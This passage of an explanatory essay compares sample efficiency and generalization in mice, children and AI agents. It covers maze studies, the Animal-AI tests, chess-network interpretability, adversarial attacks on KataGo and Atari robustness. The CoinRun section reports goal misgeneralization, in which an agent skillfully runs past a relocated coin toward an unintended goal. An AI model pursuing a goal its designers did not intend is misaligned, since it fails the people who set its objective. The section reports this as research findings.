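Animals can also learn very quickly, at least when the task suits them. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave single mice undisturbed access to a dark maze for one night. The corridors branched at 63 junctions and led to 64 dead ends. One dead end had a water port that gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds.

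Ten of the mice were thirsty, and all ten found the port within about 33 minutes. After roughly ten drinks, they learned to reach it efficiently from the entrance. The shortest route required six correct decisions with three options each, so a mouse choosing at random would have had one chance in 729 of getting them all right. By the end of the night, about three-quarters of the runs to the water contained no wrong turn. At least five of the ten also improved abruptly, when they began taking long, direct routes to the water from other parts of the maze.

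To test whether the mice were following a scent trail, the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees for four experienced animals, so that any marks on the floor or walls would lead to the wrong place. Three of the four still went to the water before visiting that place, and the fourth made one mistake first.

Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with a common laboratory task in which a mouse learns to turn a small wheel one way or the other, depending on where a light appears. The association amounts to one bit of information, but after about 10,000 trials over several weeks the mouse gets only two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect performance. The route to the water contains 6 × log₂ 3, or 9.5 bits. Per reward, the mice learned the maze thousands of times faster than mice learn the wheel task, so sample efficiency depends on the match between learner and task, in animals as well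 as in machines.

A mouse also had more experience in the maze than its ten rewards suggest, because it made about 2,000 decisions an hour, most of them while exploring. An hour's decisions are still only a fiftieth of the 100,000 actions that EfficientZero took in its two hours of each Atari game, although a maze is much simpler to see and understand than a video game.

Part of the mice's advantage may be innate. At junctions they tended to keep going rather than turn back, and to alternate left and right turns. These habits helped them find new dead ends with an efficiency of 0.39, where a perfect searcher would score 1 and a random walker 0.23. A simulated mouse with only four turning preferences reached 87 percent of the real animals' efficiency. The preferences were nearly identical in all 19 mice that explored the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that genes determine them, since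 tunnels are part of a mouse's natural surroundings.

*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022) describes a similar combination of innate and learned behavior. Mice learned the layout of an arena by exploring it before they faced any threat, and when threatened they tended to flee by the shortest route. They did not have to learn to prefer shorter routes.

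More recently, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, tested mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth whose layout could change. Normal mice solved a complex route within a few rewards and applied what they had learned to similar problems. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain regions researchers usually credit with such learning, could do the same, though they explored less efficiently and so started later. Computer models of the animals' behavior suggest that the mice did much of their learning before the first reward, as they built a model of the maze. This fits Lake and colleagues' emphasis on building models, and it shows that a mammal can build one without a neocortex or hippocampus.

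### The Animal-AI test set

A labyrinth tests one kind of ability, so researchers at Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Technical University of Valencia built a simulated laboratory in which a single program would face many kinds of animal experiment. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Animal-AI Environment* that developers usually test game-playing agents on their training tasks or very similar ones. An agent might then succeed by using a shortcut, a cue that works in training but is not what the task is about. Animal psychologists had spent a century designing experiments to rule out such shortcuts.

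The agent is a ball that rolls around a fenced arena and sees it from the ground. Green and yellow balls stand for food. Red balls and red patches of floor end the attempt. The agent loses points as time passes. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to push. Developers could arrange these objects however they liked for training, but did not see the tests. The test set had 300 tasks, each in three versions, for a total of 900 configurations divided into ten levels.

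A 2019 competition drew more than 60 entries, most of them based on deep reinforcement learning. For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave 40 of the competition's tasks to children aged six to ten as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 of the agents, leaving out any player that failed more than half of the easiest tasks. On average, the children earned 61 percent of the available points and the agents 34 percent.

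The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half. If the two groups performed equally well, this figure would be 50 percent.

| Level | What the tasks require | Chance that the agent does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | Choosing the better of several visible rewards | 43% |
| 3 | Getting around or over obstacles | 3% |
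| 4 | Avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Working out where food must be, or how to get it off a support | 13% |
| 6 | Solving earlier kinds of task with changed colors and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Continuing when the view goes dark at intervals | 19% |
| 8 | Remembering food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Comparing quantities | 14% |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25% |

The differences on the first two levels were small enough to be due to chance. On the tool-use tasks, the agents came closer to the children mainly because most children failed too. But at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible.

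The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, did better than about a fifth of the children overall. They beat the average child at several navigation tasks, including some in the dark, although they received their exact speed as numbers and the children had to read it from a display. When food was visible behind a transparent wall, both agents kept driving into the wall. Trrrrr solved one maze with the food inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was outside. An agent that understood detours should have solved both, so Trrrrr had probably learned something narrower.

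### The food on the pillar

In one of the fifth-level tasks, a green ball rests on a pillar, too high for the player to reach, and a tall box stands on the floor nearby. The player can't jump, climb the pillar or pick anything up. The solution is to get behind the box, push it into the pillar so that the ball falls off, and roll over to the ball.

Going straight toward the food, which works in most simpler tasks, only brings the player to the foot of the pillar. The player has to see that the food must be knocked down and that the box could do this. The box has no value except as a means of getting the food. Shanahan and Mitchell report that 42 percent of the children solved the task, including 60 percent of the ten-year-olds, but none of the agents did.

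The children had watched a two-minute video and played some practice levels, but neither included an object on a pillar. Shanahan and Mitchell think the children recognized a similarity to things they had done elsewhere, such as poking one object with another to make it move. They also say the comparison is unequal, because the children had years of real-world experience and whatever human evolution had given them, while the agents had experience only of a simple virtual arena.

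The unequal start matters less for judging what the trained agents could do than for judging whether reinforcement learning is a poor method, because a person who relies on a machine in a new situation can't first give it a child's years of experience. The study also favored the children in some ways. They had twice as long for each task and could learn from one task to the next, and nobody checked whether their parents helped.

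The children probably also looked less capable than they were because using a screen and a keyboard evidently made simple physical problems harder. Human infants can pull in an object with a string or hook at about 42 weeks, yet most of the six- to ten-year-olds failed the virtual versions of this task. Experience with video games explained the differences between children better than age did.

Voudouris and colleagues caution that the entries don't represent everything reinforcement learning can do, because they did not know how most developers had trained their agents. The amount of training was also small compared with OpenAI Five's. A later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, reports that Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million.

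For that 2023 paper, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained two more agents for 25 million steps. One was Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and had done well at *Minecraft*. It trained on one version of every task in the test set, an advantage the 2019 entrants lacked, but would still have placed only 25th of 64. The other used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and would have placed 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random. Both top entries from 2019 had used customized forms of PPO, so the choice and order of training tasks must have mattered a lot. More training might well have improved the newer agents.

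### Rich environments as a substitute for evolution

If evolution and childhood count as training, a machine might acquire abilities like those of animals and children from a sufficiently rich environment. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, proposed with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton that maximizing reward in such an environment is enough to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to maximize its food supply needs perception to recognize nuts, control of its body to move, memory to find the nuts it buried, and social skills to deal with rivals.

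The argument makes it less surprising that one simple goal can lead to many abilities. It doesn't show how long this would take, and Silver and his coauthors don't guarantee sample efficiency. It is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a narrow agent's environment wasn't rich enough. Mice seem to learn a maze before they find any water in it. This fits the hypothesis only if reward includes something like an inner drive to explore, which evolution would have had to supply.

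DeepMind applied a related idea in AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent trained on an enormous range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Many tasks had hidden rules that the agent had to discover, such as which two objects would turn into a third when brought together. It had several attempts at each task, and training rewarded it for using earlier attempts to do better in later ones.

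The researchers fixed the network's weights after training, so AdA could adapt only by using its memory of what had happened so far. On new tasks designed by hand, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players, often within minutes. It tried combinations and acted on the results. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce agents that do not need millions of attempts at every new task.

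AdA's quick learning came after billions of steps of slow learning, which played a role similar to evolution's. By Chollet's measure, most of what AdA learned in the slow phase would count as prior knowledge when it met a new task, just as a mouse's turning habits do. The new tasks also took place in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and rules. AdA had become general within that world, but the experiment did not test it elsewhere.

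### Language models on animal tasks

Language models get their prior knowledge mainly from text, which includes many descriptions of pillars, boxes and mazes. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge would help in the Animal-AI arena. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 40 tasks as the children. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or going forward ten units.

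The models solved some tasks in the first two levels and very few in the later ones. They did worse than the children and never better than the ten best competition agents. They failed partly because they steered poorly, so the experiment tested control as well as common sense. A model often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed the food and then had to turn around. It received no visual input while a command was running and could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, whereas the children could correct their course continuously.

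In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues at Apple removed some of the difficulty of steering. They showed leading models a tour of an environment, then asked them to judge directions and distances, choose the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. Psychologists have used shortcuts since the 1940s to test whether rats form mental maps. The models performed near chance on several of the spatial tasks, even when they saw the surroundings from above. They did much better on some tests of attention and memory, especially when they received the information as text.

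*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) had a very different result. It turned nine classic rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. The models could move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. They were told to maximize reward, but not what the goal was or what produced the reward. They could keep short notes as they went.

| Player | Average success on the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 38.0% |
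| Best model with publicly available weights (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 68.0% |
| Rodents, estimated from published experiments | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |

The largest change was in the radial arm maze, where the player has to collect food from several arms without returning to one already emptied. Rodents succeed about 70 percent of the time. The best model with public weights succeeded 10 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial. This is good evidence that a language model can keep track of where it has been, although the weaker models could not.

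The overall lead over rodents is much less certain. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from studies with different procedures and tested no animals on the text maps. Some of the maps also showed what the animal has to discover. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform, but the text map marked the platform with a symbol. A simple program that read the map and took the shortest path to any visible goal succeeded every time on tasks of this kind.

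The scoring also helped the models. Each one attempted every task in three views, with ten trials per view for most of the leading models, and only its best view counted. A model with a true success rate of 70 percent in all three views would score about 82 percent on average, because only its luckiest set of trials would count. That increase is larger than Claude Opus 4.7's lead over the rodents.

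None of the models had to recognize a wall by sight or touch, keep its balance or swim, so the scores are weak evidence of the physical understanding in which LeCun ranks machines below a rat. The scores also depend heavily on how a model receives its information. In smaller experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate ranged from 20 to 57 percent depending only on how many past moves the model could see and how many actions it chose at once.

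## What game-playing networks learn, and where they fail, 2021 to 2025

Researchers compare programs with animals and children by their behavior. They can also examine how a neural network chooses its moves, because they can record and change any number in its calculation. From 2021 onward, several groups examined chess networks this way and found human concepts and signs of planning. Others searched for positions that strong programs handle badly, and found that superhuman programs sometimes make mistakes a beginner would avoid.

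### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* whether it had nevertheless learned concepts that people use. Other researchers had found human concepts in neural networks, but those networks had learned from data people had produced or labeled, so the concepts might have come from the data.

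The main tool was a probe, a simple formula for predicting something from a network's internal numbers. For each position, the researchers calculated the value of a human concept, such as mobility (how freely a side's pieces can move) or king safety. They gave the same position to AlphaZero's network and recorded the numbers in one layer, then looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that matched the concept's value across positions. A good match on new positions means the layer holds information about the concept in an easily readable form.

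The board also holds this information, since anyone can judge the king's safety by looking at the pieces. The researchers therefore trained probes on the network's raw input as well. For many concepts, the probes worked better on the internal layers than on the input, so the network had partly calculated those concepts.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the test at many stages of training. Early on, the network's evaluations depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side still has. King safety and mobility became important much later. Many concepts appeared at about the same time, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way.

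McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only show a correlation. A layer may contain information about king safety that the rest of the network never uses. The human concepts also only partly matched the network's numbers, so it remained unclear what else AlphaZero had learned.

### New ideas for grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched its internal numbers for patterns that could serve as concepts, using complex positions they selected with the help of its training history. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it was missing from human games.

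Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's solutions, and became better at solving such positions. Their improvement is hard to explain if the network had only memorized unrelated cases, because the players would have had nothing general to learn from the examples.

Four players are too few to show how well this kind of teaching works, and their improvement doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the ideas as a grandmaster would. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides play perfectly, whereas people play fallible opponents under time limits.

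### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates, at a twentieth of a second each, would have taken one computer about 24 years.

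The network was a transformer with 270 million weights. In a transformer, the design behind language models, every part of the input can draw information directly from every other part. Given a position and a move, the network predicted Stockfish's estimate. To play, it made this prediction for each legal move and chose the move it rated highest, without examining any later position.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't account for this, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

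Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ratings from different groups of opponents aren't directly comparable, but a tournament among programs confirmed that search still made a large difference.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | not tested |
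| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | not tested | 2,711 |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero chose the move leading to the position their network rated best. With search, they ran 400 simulations per move and gained 478 and 440 Elo points, respectively. The transformer was 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, so its expected score against the teacher was about 0.09 per game.

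The experiment shows that a network can turn the results of extensive search into quick judgments that work in new positions. It can't show how the network makes those judgments. The transformer might recognize patterns that tend to go with good moves, or its layers might carry out something like a search, and either could produce the same rating.

### Signs of looking ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tried to tell these two possibilities apart. They switched off the search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and studied its network alone. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares affect its decision.

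In one of their positions, White's only winning move puts a knight on the square g6, where a pawn captures it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Considered alone, the first move just loses a knight. If the network looks ahead, it should already hold information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's move, perhaps in the numbers for h4.

To test this, the researchers copied each position and made one small change, such as adding a piece, that affected which move was best. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered copy. If the network's preference for the right move dropped sharply, the replaced numbers had contained information it needed to choose that move.

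Replacing the network's numbers for the square where the player's second move would land, in one of the later layers, cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the other squares, leaving out those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 percent.

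Jenner and colleagues also found part of this information's route. In a transformer, numbers called attention weights control how much information each square draws from each other square. One of these weights often carried information from the square of the future move to the square of the first move. Setting just this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the landing square of the future move from the network's internal numbers with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

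These interventions are stronger evidence than McGrath's probes because they changed the network's output. But the positions were far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller network did not. The results therefore show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. They also followed a single line of play in each position and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does.

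Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that Leela's network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. There was also evidence that the network considered several possible sequences of moves. How it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. Nobody programmed the network to plan, so if reasoning means planning ahead, these results count against a sharp contrast between learning and reasoning.

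### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that learns by AlphaZero's method with many improvements. It is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. In a 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed while this adversary learned from their games, unlike in self-play, where both sides improve together. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

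The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used in these games, a player gets no credit for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's.

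A Go player might dismiss this as a quibble about scoring. The researchers blocked it with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary. It found a much more serious weakness that also worked without the rule:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
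| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining ten million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games played at that level, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent, so search clearly helped KataGo but didn't make it safe from the attack. Training the adversary also took a fair amount of compute, about 14 percent as much as training KataGo.

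The adversary is a very poor Go player. The project's page *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. Elo ratings can't show the resulting circle, in which the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat the novice.

### How KataGo loses the ring

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

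The simplified position below shows the end of the attack. K marks KataGo's stones, A marks the adversary's, and the other points are empty.

```
.  .  A  A  A  A  A  .  .
.  A  K  K  K  K  K  A  .
.  A  K  A  A  *  K  A  .
.  A  K  K  K  K  K  A  .
.  .  A  A  A  A  A  .  .
```

KataGo's twelve stones form a ring, and the star is the only empty point next to the ring. It is the adversary's turn, and a stone on the star captures all twelve.

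The attack begins with the small group in the middle. KataGo surrounds it, which is normally good play, and its stones form the ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for example by connecting it to other stones while the outer wall still has gaps. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how KataGo fails to detect the danger and leaves the ring to die. In real games the ring is much larger, and losing it decides the game.

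For most of such a game, KataGo predicts with more than 99 percent confidence that it will win. Its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Most beginners would notice the problem earlier by counting the empty points next to the ring.

KataGo can miss the capture even when it searches ten million positions per move, because the attack develops over many moves and the network misjudges the ring at nearly every step. Averaging many evaluations cancels out occasional errors but can't remove one that nearly all of them share. The search corrects the error only when it follows the right line to the capture, or close to it.

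Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the error inside the network. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which one changed stone broke the ring. The network's internal values for the two positions were similar up to the 25th layer but differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. When KataGo later trained on ring positions, the values in those same places changed, which suggests that they contribute to the mistake.

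### The same mistake in other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search modeled KataGo's replies. Without further training, it still won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices, so it would be expected to win none of these games.

The attack's strategy worked much better against other Go programs when a person used it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move.

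In another game, Pelrine gave the KGS bot nine stones at the start and still won. With that advantage, a top human player would beat any opponent almost every time. In ordinary play, by contrast, Shin needed the extra stones. Other people have since used the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt, and Sai.

The contest favored the adversary in one respect, because it could play a frozen copy of KataGo any number of times. A professional who had to play the same way forever might have exploitable habits too. But a human player who lost a ring of stones would probably watch for the next one, while KataGo repeats the mistake until someone retrains it.

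### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go program.

KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest defense, training the program against the attack. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which lost 94.1 percent of 2,000 games to a May 2023 KataGo network even when the network played without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against KataGo's improved networks, it won 47 percent of its games against the May network searching 4,096 positions per move.

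Tseng and colleagues then tried to defend KataGo against new attacks. They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. After each round, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had already played. It remained vulnerable to new ones, although they all used some form of the ring.

The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo used convolution, in which each step combines information only from nearby points. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large groups. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a version designed for images. The program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

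| Program | Type of new attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
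| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI, where several of the team worked. The other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

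The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary was almost harmless when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

The programs failed to learn the general idea. To a person, the different rings look like minor variations on one trick, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. KataGo trained on many examples and still failed when the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself may rarely encounter such positions, because neither side has learned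 to exploit them.

Since these tests, KataGo's main training run has switched to transformers. Its developers describe the new networks, introduced in August 2026, as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them as of early December 2026, so it isn't known whether they still lose the ring. The vision transformer failed, so switching to a transformer doesn't by itself guarantee a fix, but the new KataGo networks have a different design and far more training.

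### Atari agents that fail when a game gets easier

The KataGo attacks required an opponent that searched for weaknesses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that Atari agents could fail without such an opponent. Earlier researchers had shown that agents did worse when a game became harder, but people do too, so Blüml and colleagues looked mainly at changes that made games easier.

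The HackAtari software changes numbers in a game's memory while the game runs. In one version of *Frostbite*, the ice floes line up and stop moving. In a modified *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. A version of *Kangaroo* removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so the player can walk safely to the goal.

*Pong* shows why such a change can hurt an agent's play. Two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth across the screen. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so their heights are closely related, and an agent can learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. This shortcut works almost perfectly as long as the opponent behaves as usual.

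In HackAtari's version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. If it stops near the top of the screen while the ball is heading for the bottom, a person watching the ball has no difficulty, but an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle goes to the top and misses.

The shortcut is hard to discover without changing the game. Researchers can map the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice, but for *Pong* these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would conclude that the agent was using everything that mattered. Researchers could see how it used that information only by changing the game.

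Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online to play 15 games, with at least eight people per game. Participants practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Their scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the games, usually by a lot. They were slightly lower in *Bank Heist* and more clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the change was a new maze rather than an obvious simplification.

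The agents had practiced for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. IMPALA was the most robust of those that learned directly from the screen, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen coped well with changes of color, and one type, SCoBots, lost less than 30 percent of its score on nine games. Most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in score.

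The contrast looks sharper than it would on average because Blüml and colleagues picked changes that had hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle well. An agent's score can also drop a lot and still be high. Over a wider set of about 30 changed games, IMPALA's typical score remained above that of an expert human player.

Each of these agents had also trained on only one version of one game, whereas language models bring much broader knowledge to a new game. The results are strong evidence that a high score on a fixed game doesn't show which cues an agent uses, but they don't show that every learning system would fail in the same way.

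### CoinRun: the right skills for the wrong goal

More varied training doesn't always remedy this. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The software generates new levels, so an agent can't just memorize one course. Blüml and colleagues note that this variety did not prevent the problem that Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and three colleagues described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

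In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It was competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, unlike an agent in *Pong* that played badly when it lost its usual cue.

Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned which goal mattered from more practice on those levels. The obstacles varied, but the coin's position, the one feature that could have separated the two goals, stayed fixed. A designer has to think of such a feature before varying it, and that becomes harder as the setting becomes less like a game.

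### Planning and blind spots in one network

Evidence of planning and of blind spots comes mostly from different programs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found both in Leela's chess network, the network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues used positions where the move that usually looks sensible is wrong and a short calculation finds the right one.

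Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. Playing strength rose from layer to layer, but in many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move and the final output did not. Using almost the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

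About 46 percent of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those needed only two moves by the winning side. In 87 percent, the solution required giving up material. The network usually chose a quiet move instead, even though in 97 percent of the puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose.

The researchers repeated the earlier tests to see whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, and found it working much as usual. The square of the future move was still unusually important, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the correct answer was lost only at the last step of the final layer.

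Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the correct solution. They measured how the moves favored at each layer would affect factors such as the safety of the player's own king and the threats against the opponent. Later layers increasingly favored safety. When the researchers altered the network's internal numbers to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helped.

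The final layer makes the network much stronger in ordinary games. In a tournament between the different layers, the network was rated 2,268 with the final layer and 1,670 when the calculation stopped one layer earlier. The final layer discards many brilliant sacrifices but still improves play overall, probably because most moves that give away a piece are bad.

The training had not rewarded the wrong answers either. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training examples, and it put an average of 93 percent of its visits on the correct move. The network would have learned the right answers if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. It applied a habit that works in common positions but not in these rare ones.

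The causal tests covered only one network, and the measures of safety came from an older version of Stockfish, so those measures may not match whatever Leela's network uses. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can find a correct plan internally and still play the wrong move.

KataGo's mistake may have a similar cause, since its way of judging groups works in nearly every game but fails on a ring. With enough search, Leela can solve the forgotten chess puzzles, because the winning line is short and leads to positions that its network evaluates correctly. But KataGo has to search a much longer line through positions that its network also misjudges, and even searching ten million positions per move was often not enough.

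## Language models and unfamiliar games, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the chess, Go and Atari networks, language models start a new game with broad knowledge, so anyone who ranked machines below animals had to explain what the models still lacked. LeCun said they lacked an understanding of the physical world, and Sutton said they could not learn from what happens to them.

### LeCun's cat

Before the rat, LeCun's usual example was a house cat, which remembers, plans its movements and knows roughly what the objects around it will do. He thought language models couldn't acquire such knowledge because text contains too little of it. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the amount of text a model trains on with the amount of visual data a child receives. A large model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13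 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At LeCun's estimate of 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, the child has received about 10^15 bytes, some fifty times as much.

This comparison counts bytes rather than useful information. The view of a room changes little from one second to the next, while text is much less repetitive. The child's advantage is therefore probably smaller than the byte counts indicate, though text leaves out much that everybody already knows.

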